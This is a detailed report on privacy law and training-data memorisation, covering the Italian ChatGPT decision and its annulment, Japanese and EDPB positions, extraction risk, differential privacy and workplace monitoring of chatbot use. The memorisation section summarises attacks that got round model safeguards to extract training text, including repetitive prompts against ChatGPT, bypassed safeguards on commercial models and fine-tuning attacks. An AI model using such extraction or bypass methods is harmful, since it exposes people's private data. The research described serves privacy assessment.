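The regulator held that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal ground for training before it launched ChatGPT. This is narrower than a finding that OpenAI had no legal basis for training, which is how commentators often summarise the decision. The company and its outside lawyers began documenting their assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had taken it up as a service. The regulator answered that a company's duties can't depend on whether its product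 becomes popular. It did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training, and passed that question to the Irish regulator.

The regulator also found that OpenAI had not properly told people about the training. In March 2023 the privacy policy existed only in English and said that the company used content to improve and develop its services. The regulator thought an ordinary reader would not connect this familiar phrase with training generative AI. A pop-up did warn users that trainers might review their chats to improve OpenAI's systems, but the regulator held that such notices could only supplement the privacy policy. Neither the policy nor the pop-up informed people who didn't use ChatGPT.

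That reasoning matters for a provider that trains on user inputs under its published terms. Terms that mention only "improvement" may not tell users enough, and the insurer's client will not see any terms on the provider's website.

The Italian regulator dealt with the March 2023 fault separately. OpenAI had reported it within 72 hours, but only to the Irish regulator. Since OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, the Italian regulator held that it should have notified the authority in every country whose residents were affected, including Italy, where 440 users may have been affected.

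| What OpenAI did wrong, according to the regulator | Fine |
|---|---|
| Did not show a legal ground for training in time, did not explain the training, did not check users' ages | €9 million |
| Did not notify the Italian regulator of the March 2023 breach | €320,000 |
| Ran an information campaign without agreeing it with the regulator, and on too small a scale | €5.68 million |

The order at the end of the decision lists Article 32, on security, among the provisions OpenAI violated, but the reasoning names Article 33, on notifying breaches. This is presumably a mistake, but anyone who reads only the order could wrongly conclude that the regulator found OpenAI's security inadequate.

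### The court's annulment

OpenAI appealed to Rome's ordinary court, the Tribunale di Roma, which in March 2025 suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Italian regulator lacked the power to decide, and did not examine the rest. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's training was lawful, but no valid finding against the training remains.

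Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main establishment in one EU country deals with that country's regulator on cross-border matters. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian regulator opened formal proceedings. The Italian regulator kept the violations it regarded as finished and sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court held that the Italian regulator should have transferred everything, because it had not yet reached a final decision. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion and reasoned that a regulator's power to act can't depend on first deciding how long each violation lasted, since that is part of the merits.

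The Italian decision illustrates the court's concern. It treats the failure to identify a legal ground as complete on 30 November 2022, the launch date, but describes the violations as lasting until 30 March 2023 when assessing their seriousness.

The law firm Advant Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) expects that the Irish regulator will presumably take up the same allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on the European Law Blog, doubts that it can. It argues that the Irish regulator's power comes from OpenAI's presence in Ireland, which did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT, so perhaps no authority can now punish what happened then. The critique identifies a real gap, because the judgment explains why Italy lost its power but not how Ireland gained it. However, the EDPB opinion describes transferred proceedings as continuing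 before the new lead regulator, which suggests that the Board expected that regulator to be able to finish them. In any case, the gap concerns only past conduct, and the Irish regulator can still examine how OpenAI trains on chats today.

### Other European action

By March 2026 no other European regulator had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The paper also says regulators have changed companies' behaviour without fines. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish regulator, Meta paused its plans to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts in Europe. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, better ways to object and further technical safeguards. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot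 made by its affiliate xAI, and X agreed to stop permanently.

Both disputes concerned whether the companies could lawfully use the posts, and there is no data breach in the account of either. They are only a partial guide to pasted prompts, because a Facebook user who publishes a post has at least chosen to show it to strangers, whereas the insurer's client told a claims department about an injury in order to get paid.

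The Italian regulator has continued to act against AI companies. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The violations included gaps in its privacy notice and delays in assessing the risks and in appointing an EU representative. The GDPR requires a representative only from companies without an EU establishment, which probably explains how the regulator avoided the problem that defeated its OpenAI decision. The report mentions neither training nor a breach.

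### Japan's test for prompts

The European cases dealt with the AI company's duties. In a June 2023 notice, Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, also addressed organisations like the insurer. According to the translation in Monolith Law's *The Japanese Personal Information Protection Commission Issues a Warning*, a business should enter personal data into a generative AI service only as far as its stated purpose for the data requires. The business itself may break the law if it lacks the person's consent and the provider uses the data for anything except producing the answer. The Commission therefore tells businesses to check that the provider does not use the data for machine learning.

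Training matters much more under the Japanese notice than in the Netherlands or Victoria, where the clerk's act of pasting can be a breach or a contravention whatever the provider does next. Under the notice, whether the same act is a problem can depend on whether the provider trains on the data. The idea is presumably close to the European distinction between processors and controllers.

The phrase "anything except producing the answer", read literally, would also cover keeping prompts for 30 days to detect abuse, which business services commonly do. The notice says only that such handling may break the law, and its advice focuses on machine learning, so the Commission probably did not mean to rule out ordinary safety logs. A cautious Japanese insurer could still ask its provider for zero data retention.

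The Commission issued separate guidance to OpenAI on 1 June, telling it not to collect sensitive personal information for machine learning without consent, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023). TRT World's *Japan raises concerns over ChatGPT-maker's data collection practices* (2023) reported that the Commission also told OpenAI to minimise the sensitive data it collects for that purpose, and said it might take further action if it had more concerns. The Commission was warning OpenAI about future conduct and did not classify anything as a breach.

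### Is training itself a breach?

Whether training on a user's input is a privacy breach depends on whether the provider was entitled to train on it and whether the user was entitled to send it.

The Italian decision, though annulled, is the most useful evidence on whether a provider commits a breach by training on consumer chats as its terms allow, because it dealt with a leak and with training in the same case. The regulator treated the leak as a breach that OpenAI should have reported, and the training as a failure of legal basis and transparency. If it had considered unlawful training a breach, it would have had good reason to charge OpenAI with not reporting that too, but it didn't. This doesn't settle the law, though it fits the GDPR's definition of a breach.

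Training on a client's data can be unlawful even when the provider's published terms allow it. A claim file usually describes injuries, and the GDPR forbids the use of health data unless a listed exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions. The clerk's setting does not count as the client's explicit consent, so a provider that trains on the medical details would need another exception, and it's hard to see which one. OpenAI's best answer is that it filters such details out, but that only covers the details the filter catches.

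A provider that trains on a business customer's files against the contract is in a worse position, because it will struggle to find any legal ground for doing so. Under HIPAA or Singapore's law the unauthorised use can itself be a breach, while under the GDPR much depends on whether anyone new saw the files. OpenAI's description of its methods suggests that someone new often would see them, because people check and label chats before training. If those people worked for an outside firm that the insurer never approved, the insurer could point to an unauthorised disclosure without arguing that training is a breach. An insurer that learns of such training should therefore first ask who handled its files before the training.

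The clerk's private account is a different case because the insurer never allowed the provider to have the file. If the paste was a breach, it became one when the clerk sent the file, and turning training off beforehand would not have prevented it. Later training does not obviously create a second breach, but it makes the first one worse because the insurer loses any realistic chance of getting the provider to remove all trace of the file. An insurer that assesses the risk on the day of the paste may therefore have to reassess it if it later finds that training was on.

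## How models memorise personal data and how it is extracted

Training a model on the claim file does the client little direct harm unless somebody can extract the details. That depends on memorisation, which means that the model has stored particular training text in a form it can reproduce. Researchers have extracted training text from many models, but mostly from books and web pages. There is much less evidence about whether models reproduce what users type.

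### Why some text stays reproducible

Each training step makes the token that actually came next a little more probable. Most of the improvement in prediction comes from learning general patterns. In an accident report, "the other driver failed to" probably leads to "stop" or "brake", and a model trained on a thousand such reports learns almost nothing from one more. A policy number follows no pattern, so the model can predict its digits better only by making that number more likely after the particular words that precede it, which amounts to storing it.

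A single adjustment to the weights is small, and later ones can overwrite it, but adjustments add up when the same text is repeated. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises research by Carlini and colleagues which found that memorisation increases with repetition, model size and prompt length. Larger models have more weights available to store individual passages. A longer prompt makes memorised text easier to extract because it matches fewer documents. Thousands of letters begin "Dear Sir or Madam", but probably only one continues with a particular claim number and date.

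Large language models cannot memorise all their pre-training text. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), who work for BfDI, Germany's federal data protection regulator, put the training text of Meta's Llama 3 70B at 15 trillion tokens. The model has 70 billion weights, so there were more than 200 tokens for each weight. That ratio protects most ordinary pre-training text from being memorised. Text has less protection in fine-tuning, when companies add users' chats, because the set of examples is far smaller and the model may easily memorise it.

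Fine-tuning also comes last. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models whose training text and intermediate versions are open to researchers, and found that a lot of memorisation happens early in training. Later training may erase text memorised that early. A chat added near the end goes through few later adjustments, so it is probably at more risk than a web page that appeared equally often.

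### What researchers count as memorised

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) counts a passage as memorised if the model gives it an unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights encode it. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. A model can memorise text that no known prompt brings out.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a known training document and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. They call memorisation found this way discoverable. The tester must already have the document, so the test measures what the model has stored more than what an outsider could obtain. The client's concern is extractable memorisation,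 where somebody without the document can find a prompt that produces the text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists a version for rare text, called k-eidetic memorisation, in which the right prompt produces a passage that appears in no more than k training examples, with k being 1 for a claim file that one clerk pasted once.

Tests that count only exact matches can understate how much personal data a model reveals. If the claim file says "fractured wrist" and the model writes "broken wrist", the test finds no match, but the model still reveals the injury. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn facts without memorising the documents that contained them.

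Tests can also overstate memorisation, because a good model can guess a predictable ending. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, passages from Wikipedia with the last ten tokens missing. It correctly completed 7.54% of the passages from its training data. It completed comparable passages from outside that data about 24% as often, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were guesses. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) trained a model on data from which 1,000 memorised passages had been removed, and the model could still complete a significant share of them. So a plausible sentence about the client from a chatbot doesn't prove that it has stored the claim file.

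### One try and ten thousand tries

A model produces text token by token, so the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a 90% chance, the passage has a chance of about 0.5% (0.9^50).

Chatbots usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The usual test for discoverable memorisation doesn't account for this. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), the test runs the model once, always picking the most likely token, and records only whether the text appears. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposes measuring how likely the text is to appear at least once in a given number of tries.

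If one try yields the text with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the chance that one try produces the text, is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The usual test would almost certainly give a negative result. But with 10,000 tries, the chance of seeing the text at least once is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The chance is below 100% because the text appears once on average, but sometimes more than once and sometimes never. Reaching 99% would take about 46,000 tries, which is easy for a program unless the provider limits how many requests one customer can send.

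Text that a model is less likely to produce is much harder to extract. If the chance is one in a billion per try, 10,000 tries succeed only 0.001% of the time. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had demonstrably memorised some 50-token book passages even though it gave them a probability as low as 10^−21, or in some cases 10^−27. At 10^−21, even a trillion tries would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Cooper and colleagues therefore use the term "extractable memorisation" only where the model is nearly certain to produce the text within a realistic number of tries.

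The formula also leaves out the difficulty of telling which outputs are true. In the 63% example, the attacker gets about one true passage among 10,000 outputs, and many of the false ones may look just as convincing. Statistical tests can help to rank them. An attacker can check a phone number by ringing it, but has no such easy way to check a diagnosis.

### Books and web pages

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published an early attack on GPT-2, a large language model. They had it generate a large amount of text, some of it prompted with openings taken from the internet, and picked out the passages it seemed to predict unusually well. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that such early work recovered hundreds of exact training passages, including rare and sensitive ones. A model can therefore reveal sensitive details even if they are not widely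 repeated in its training data.

In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from various models. ChatGPT was harder because OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant, which mostly stops it from producing text like the web pages it learned from. The researchers used simple, repetitive prompts to make it stop behaving as an assistant, and it then produced memorised text that the further training had hidden but not removed.

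Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a novel and asked it to continue, after bypassing the safeguards of two of them. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel they recovered nearly word for word.

| Model | Did the researchers have to get round its safeguards? | Share of the novel recovered |
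|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes, with about 20 times as many attempts as for Claude | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced these four, but the method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025.

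The experiment is strong evidence that a provider's safeguards may fail to hold back memorised text, but weak evidence about the claim file. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, and anybody can look up its first sentence. A letter to an insurer is not repeated like this, and the public cannot look up how it begins.

### Text from conversations

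The closest evidence on conversations comes from *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026). Task bots are chatbots for a narrow job, such as making bookings. The researchers fine-tuned models on dialogues and short structured records of what each user wanted, then tried to extract the records from the models.

Without any hint about a user's record, the best attack on single values, such as phone numbers, reached a precision of 67%, so about two in three of the values it produced came from the training data. Precision doesn't measure what share of all the phone numbers leaked. For complete records, precision was only 26%. When the researchers supplied part of a record and asked for the rest, precision rose to 100% for single values in the best case, and to over 70% for complete records.

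Someone who already knows the client's name and the date of the accident would therefore have a better chance of extracting personal data than a stranger guessing at random. But success rates would probably be much lower against a general chatbot. A task bot learns from a small set of similar conversations to produce the kind of record the attacker wants, while OpenAI, for example, filters personal details out of chats before mixing the chats with other training material.

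Fine-tuning can also make a model reveal private data that it no longer reveals when asked directly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, had language models write plausible guesses at the private information, kept the guesses that the target model rated as likely, and trained the target a little further on them. Across six fairly small open models, this raised the recovery of private associations by 6 to 21 percentage points. Earlier attacks of this kind needed real private data similar to the original training data, which an outsider seldom has. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the model, so the method threatens openly released models, and perhaps services that let customers fine-tune, more than ordinary chat services.

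*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes fine-tuning diffusion language models on pairs of prompts and replies to test whether an attacker who knows a reply can recover the private prompt. These models can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so an attacker can work backwards from the reply. The researchers had to induce the memorisation themselves because they had no access to the original training data of existing models.

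None of these conversation experiments recovered an ordinary user's chat from a commercial chatbot, but this is only mildly reassuring because outside researchers could not confirm such a leak. They can check a model's output against a web page, but only the provider and the insurer could check it against the clerk's chat.

### Differential privacy

A provider can limit memorisation while it trains a model. Differential privacy is a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any single record changes the result only slightly. In symbols:

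P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here D is the training data with the client's record, and D′ is the same data without it. M is the training procedure, and S is any set of models it might produce. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much difference one record can make, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. The guarantee also covers anything people later do with the model, including trying to extract data from it.

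Suppose an attacker using a model trained without the claim file has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the client's six-digit claim number. If the provider adds the file and trains with ε = 2, that chance can rise to at most about 7.4 in a million (e^2 ≈ 7.4), plus δ. Ordinary training does not guarantee any such limit.

To get this guarantee, the provider trains the model by calculating a separate correction for each record instead of one for the whole batch, shrinking any above a fixed size, and adding random noise to the total. An unusual detail such as a policy number can then no longer have a recognisable effect of its own on the model. But the noise also hides useful rare facts, so the model usually performs worse, and the separate corrections take more computing power.

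The guarantee depends on what the provider counts as one record. If one record is one chat, and clerks discuss the same client in ten chats, the factor for the client rises from e^2 to e^20, or about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful limit. Some providers might instead count everything one user typed as one record. That would protect the clerk, but it may not fully protect the client, whose details may be spread over several clerks' accounts.

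The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells regulators to look for techniques such as differential privacy when a company says its model is anonymous. The filters and human checks that OpenAI described to the Italian regulator can remove much personal data, but they offer no guarantee comparable to differential privacy's for the data they miss.

Developers can prevent verbatim recall without differential privacy, even of text repeated in the training data. *Apertus* (2025) reports a test on two openly released models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, whose developers changed the training method to discourage memorisation. They planted passages from the Project Gutenberg library of old books in the training data up to 128 times. Even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens, the models recalled the planted passages no better than passages they had not been trained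 on. The test covered only the wording of the passages, not the facts in them.

### A record sent once

A stranger could extract the client's injury from a chatbot only if the clerk used an account that allowed training on its chats, the provider selected that chat for training, its filters missed the details, and the model memorised them. The stranger would also have to find a prompt that works and recognise the right answer. Each condition makes the outcome less likely.

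Researchers have measured how weakly models learn text that appears once. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method that deliberately strengthens memorisation, and tests it on passages that occur exactly once in the training data. The average error on the passages' endings fell from 3.42 without the method to 2.94 at its strongest setting. If these are averages per token, as such figures usually are, the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 3% before and 5% after. At 5%, the chance of producing a given ten-token phrase would be about one in ten trillion, though the model may do much better than average on a few passages.

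The risk is higher when three colleagues paste the same file at different stages of a claim, because its text then appears more than once in the training data. Insurers also use standard forms, so an attacker can supply the wording that comes just before the claimant's name. The attacker may also be an angry former spouse who already knows half the file and wants only the rest.

Opinions on the general risk differ widely. Germany's federal regulator collected 30 usable replies to a consultation in summer 2025, more than half from business. In Bortnikov and Gosten's breakdown of views on extraction, 37% considered the risk real or high and 27% considered it low. Some of those who considered it low argued that only public figures' data can be extracted, which would mean little risk for an insurer's ordinary client. Bortnikov and Gosten also point out that many existing studies looked at memorisation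 in general, not at personal data.

A stranger is very unlikely to extract any one ordinary claim file. The clerk's insurer should worry more about the provider's stored copy, which is complete and readable. The provider, however, has to consider every chat it trained on. If each chat had a one in ten million chance of being extracted, a provider that trained on a billion chats could expect about a hundred extractions.

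Regulators can reduce the risk by keeping such data out of training. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private messages that their AI agents can access (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). The commission's reason was that such training intrudes on people who don't use the service. That would seem to apply to the insurer's client too, but the companies' commitment doesn't cover a file that a clerk pastes into a chat.

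### Does the model itself hold personal data?

If the client's details are in the weights, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the chats. Copying the model to another company would then pass on her data, and anyone who stole the weights would have it too. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR covers only the model's inputs and outputs.

Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view in its July 2024 paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. The authority argues that a model doesn't store the name "Mia Müller", only tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and numbers that express how likely one token is to follow another. It compares these with things that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a person or describes one, but in the authority's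 view the tokens and the relationships between them do neither.

The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data, but doubted that this changed the legal answer. A model's output can match real text by chance. Extraction also takes expertise, and the attacker needs the original training data to check the result. Under the Court's case law, data are personal only if somebody can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority thought that extraction might require both unlawful means and disproportionate effort.

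It therefore concluded that people can't demand that a company erase their data from a model, though they can demand this for the model's inputs and outputs. It also concluded that a company that later uses a model is not responsible if the developer trained it unlawfully.

The argument from fragments would apply to any computer file, because every file consists of pieces that mean nothing separately. The authority answers that nobody has a key that could restore all of a model's training data. That is true, but the client cares about one paragraph, and Ahmed and colleagues later recovered nearly all of a novel. The authority was right about chance matches, as the guessed Wikipedia endings confirm. Its point about effort is weaker now, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the novel when the researchers simply asked.

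The EDPB adopted its opinion on 17 December 2024, after the Irish regulator asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The Board answered no. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if the developer never meant the model to reveal them, so regulators must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of a query returning their data, intentionally or not, are both insignificant.

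Both authorities rely on the same paragraph of a 2016 Court of Justice judgment, but the Board applies it more strictly. It counts accidental disclosures, while Hamburg was concerned mainly with deliberate attacks. It also wants regulators to consider unintended third parties who obtain the model, so a model that only employees can use may count as anonymous when a public one would not. The company has to document why it considers the model anonymous, and tests showing that the model resists known attacks don't prove that it would resist others. If a regulator can't confirm the model's anonymity, it may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

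The Board's approach fits the research better. Researchers have recovered anything from none of the passages planted in the Apertus models to almost all of a novel, so one answer for every model is bound to be wrong for some. Its weakness is that the Board doesn't attach a number to the word "insignificant". A probability of one in 10,000 per try would surely be too high and 10^−21 would surely be low enough, but companies must guess the threshold between them.

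Under Hamburg's position, an insurer that buys a model from somebody else could use it regardless of how it was trained. Under the EDPB's opinion, if the model still contains personal data, regulators should consider whether the insurer properly checked that the developer had not processed such data unlawfully. The check can be less thorough when the insurer's use poses little risk.

Other authorities have mostly moved towards the EDPB's position. In October 2023, Denmark's regulator concluded that a model contains no personal data, comparing it to a statistical report. But according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, Baden-Württemberg's regulator told providers in October 2024 to assess whether outsiders could receive personal data as output. Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), said in July 2025 that models can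 reproduce personal information verbatim. In its consultation, two thirds of the replies favoured judging each model by its risk. The rest split evenly between treating models as always anonymous and never anonymous. Bortnikov and Gosten note that the "always anonymous" view contradicts the EDPB's position.

Courts have come closest to the question in copyright cases. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court held that memorised works inside a model can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal as of January 2026 (Ahmed et al., 2026). In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the CJEU not to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He nonetheless takes the view that training on protected works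 involves reproducing them (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His advice doesn't bind the Court.

These cases can't settle the privacy question, because they concern copyright in works, not people's rights under the GDPR. But if appeal courts accept that a model's weights can contain a song, it will be harder to argue that they can never contain a patient's letter.

### Whose breach an extraction would be

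Hamburg and the EDPB consider extraction to decide whether a model contains personal data. Whether a particular extraction is a reportable breach is a separate question that must be answered from the general definition of a breach.

If a stranger obtains the client's medical details from a chatbot, that is an unauthorised disclosure on any ordinary reading. To be a personal data breach under the GDPR, it must also result from a breach of security. An attacker who gets round a provider's safeguards has fairly clearly breached security. It is less clear that security has been breached when a chatbot reveals the details in answer to an innocent question, because no one has broken into anything. The best comparison is the ChatGPT fault of March 2023, which the Italian regulator treated as a breach although no outsider had attacked OpenAI. A provider could reply that the 2023 fault sent stored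 records to the wrong users, whereas a model composes new text that may happen to be true.

That reply will sometimes be right. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen, October 2026) discusses a complaint about ChatGPT that the Irish regulator is now handling. The chatbot had produced a false story that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children, giving his full name and some details that resembled his real life. Jansen treats this as a question of accuracy. If a chatbot attached an invented injury to the client's real name, inaccuracy would again be the more natural complaint, because the provider would have disclosed little that was real.

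When the details are real, the breach is most likely the provider's, because the provider is the controller for the training and runs the service that gave out the data. The insurer's own breach happened earlier, when the clerk pasted the file.

If the insurer instead pays a provider to fine-tune a private model on its claim files, the insurer is the controller. If a policyholder then gets another client's details out of its chatbot, the insurer has to decide whether to report it. The task-bot results suggest this arrangement is more dangerous, because the model learns from a narrow set of similar records and outsiders may know their format.

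A provider may learn of an extraction from the people who carried it out. Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results on 9 September 2025, three months before making them public, and the first three acknowledged the message. Their results concerned novels, but if the models had produced patients' letters, the message could well have started the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach, and the providers would have had to establish whose letters they were.

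## What an organisation can detect

An insurer usually gets no warning when a clerk pastes a claim file into a model, though researchers who extract text from a model can warn its provider. The insurer can check its own devices and network and ask its staff, which may show what was sent. Only the provider's systems record what happened to the file afterwards, so the insurer has to ask the provider or test the model from outside.

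### What the office can record

A browsing log is the easiest record to keep. When a work computer connects to a chatbot's website, the office network can log the device, the site's address and the time. Encryption keeps the text out of the log. Some network equipment also measures how much data the computer sends, and a five-megabyte upload suggests someone attached a file.

To see the text, the insurer must catch it before encryption or decrypt it on the way out. If the insurer installs its own security certificate on work computers, a gateway on the office network can decrypt the connection, scan the contents and encrypt them again before sending them on. A managed browser, which the insurer controls through central settings or an extension, can check the text while it is still on the clerk's computer. It can often distinguish a work login from a private one, even when both use the same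 web address.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for patterns such as policy numbers or bank details, and it can compare a document with stored fingerprints of the insurer's own files. It should recognise a pasted claim form, but it will probably miss the clerk's own description of a claimant, such as "a baker in our village who lost two fingers in March", even though the neighbours would know at once who that was.

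Business accounts usually include audit logs for administrators, and some plans let the employer export whole conversations. On those plans, the insurer can read what the clerk sent.

| Tool | What it can record | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing logs | Device, site, time, sometimes the amount of data sent | The text, and whether the account was private |
| Network inspection | Text and files sent through the office network | Apps that reject the substitute certificate; devices on other networks |
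| Managed browser | Pastes, uploads and often the type of account | Other browsers and desktop apps, unless the employer blocks them |
| DLP | Text that matches known patterns or documents | Paraphrases, photographs, unusual identifying details |
| Business audit logs | Logins, settings and on some plans the conversations | Every account outside the contract |

A clerk can get round all five by photographing the screen with a personal phone and giving the picture to a chatbot. If the clerk instead e-mails the file home and pastes its contents into a chatbot there, the insurer may have a record of the e-mail but not of the paste.

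AI features inside approved software are harder to notice because the clerk isn't trying to get around any rule. A PDF reader or a video-call program may gain a "summarise" button in a routine update. The text goes to a company the insurer approved years ago, so the browsing log looks the same as before. The insurer is more likely to find such features by reviewing its list of suppliers than by monitoring its network.

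Monitoring also has drawbacks. An insurer that stores everything its staff paste into a model builds a second collection of its clients' data, along with whatever staff type about their own health or debts. It needs a legal ground for storing this data and has to keep it secure. If it deletes the logs after a month, it can't use them to investigate older pastes.

The available figures on unapproved use measure different things. The Dutch national survey of private AI accounts covers phones and home computers but depends on honest answers. Eindhoven's count of uploaded files includes only those that passed through its own systems, which must have recorded uploads as well as visits. Neither figure shows what share contained personal data, and an employer that knows only the number of visits to a chatbot can't work out that share.

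### What the Victorian logs left open

The Victorian child protection department had only browsing logs, which showed who had opened the ChatGPT website on a department device. OVIC explains that an employer can't view a worker's ChatGPT history, even if the worker logs in on the employer's own system. It was therefore "impossible to objectively verify" what the worker who wrote the court report had entered, and OVIC decided the question on the balance of probabilities.

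In April 2024 the department's chief information officer e-mailed the nearly 900 employees who had visited the site and asked for examples of constructive and safe use. Ten replied, with examples such as translation, essay writing and a macro for Outlook. OVIC had opened its investigation the month before, so staff had little reason to report unsafe use.

The department also looked for traces of ChatGPT in finished documents. Senior child protection staff reviewed 796 cases and found signs of its use in 100, including American spelling, overly sophisticated language and very positive descriptions of families. They sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the poor practice they had also found in the unit. Even when reviewers agree, style is weak evidence of what a worker sent to the chatbot, because a worker who removed every name could have received much the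 same text as one who pasted in the whole file.

Colleagues who had seen the worker demonstrate ChatGPT gave the most direct evidence of what the worker had entered. The worker's use of it had been well known in the team for three or four months, possibly longer, but the department learned of it only when a lawyer questioned the report. An insurer may learn more from a team leader who can raise this kind of use without getting anyone dismissed than from another year of browsing logs.

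### What the provider can confirm

A business contract gives the insurer a right to evidence. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to give the controller the information it needs to check compliance, and to allow audits, including inspections. Large providers tend to offer an outside auditor's report instead, because letting every customer inspect their data centres would be impractical.

Accounting firms issue SOC 2, a common type of report. The fuller version, Type 2, covers whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, and the auditors usually test a sample of cases. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing information security. These documents are decent evidence that the provider's deletion and access controls generally work, but they don't show what happened to the clerk's file. The insurer should also check which products they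 cover, because a report on the business service may not extend to the consumer one.

To learn about a particular file, the insurer has to ask narrower questions. A provider that simply confirms deletion may mean only the copy in the user's history, so the insurer should ask separately about backups, flagged chats, feedback and copies set aside for training. Even with a specific written answer, the insurer is relying on the provider's word, but a false answer would expose the provider to a claim for breach of contract. The provider can also give a wrong answer by mistake, as OpenAI's late discovery of more chat logs suggests.

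An organisation can more easily establish whether a person read the file, at least in principle. OpenAI, for example, could search its access logs for the insurer's account. An insurer that wants such a search should write the right to it into the contract, because the provider could dispute whether a general audit clause covers it. The result would be reliable only if the logs also covered access by outside contractors and access to copies that the provider had already separated from the account.

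To tell a customer whether its chats were used for training, the provider would need to know which chats went into which data set and which models it trained on that set. The customer has no technical way to check the answer. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), by the Google researchers Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, states that users and outside auditors cannot verify whether documents supplied to a model are later used to train it.

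If the clerk used a private account, the insurer has no right to an audit. The clerk can still export the account's history, which should contain the exact text of anything pasted, unless someone has deleted it. This export is probably the best evidence available, and the insurer should ask for it before the clerk deletes the chat or leaves the company.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets the client ask a controller for a copy of her data, the purposes of its use, the storage period and the recipients or kinds of recipient. The insurer can't make this request for itself, because the right belongs to the person the data describe. The provider has filed the chat under the clerk's account, so it may not find the client's details unless she can say whose account it was. A company's own staff generally don't count as recipients, so the reply need not list the employees who read the file.

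### Testing whether a model has seen a text

If the provider's answer is unsatisfactory, the insurer might try to question the model itself. Asking a chatbot whether it was trained on a claim file is useless, because it has no record of its training data to consult. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. It uses the fact that training makes a text easier for the model to predict. The usual starting point is the average log-probability of the text's tokens:

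score = (1/L) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ given x₁) + … + log p(x_L given all earlier tokens)]

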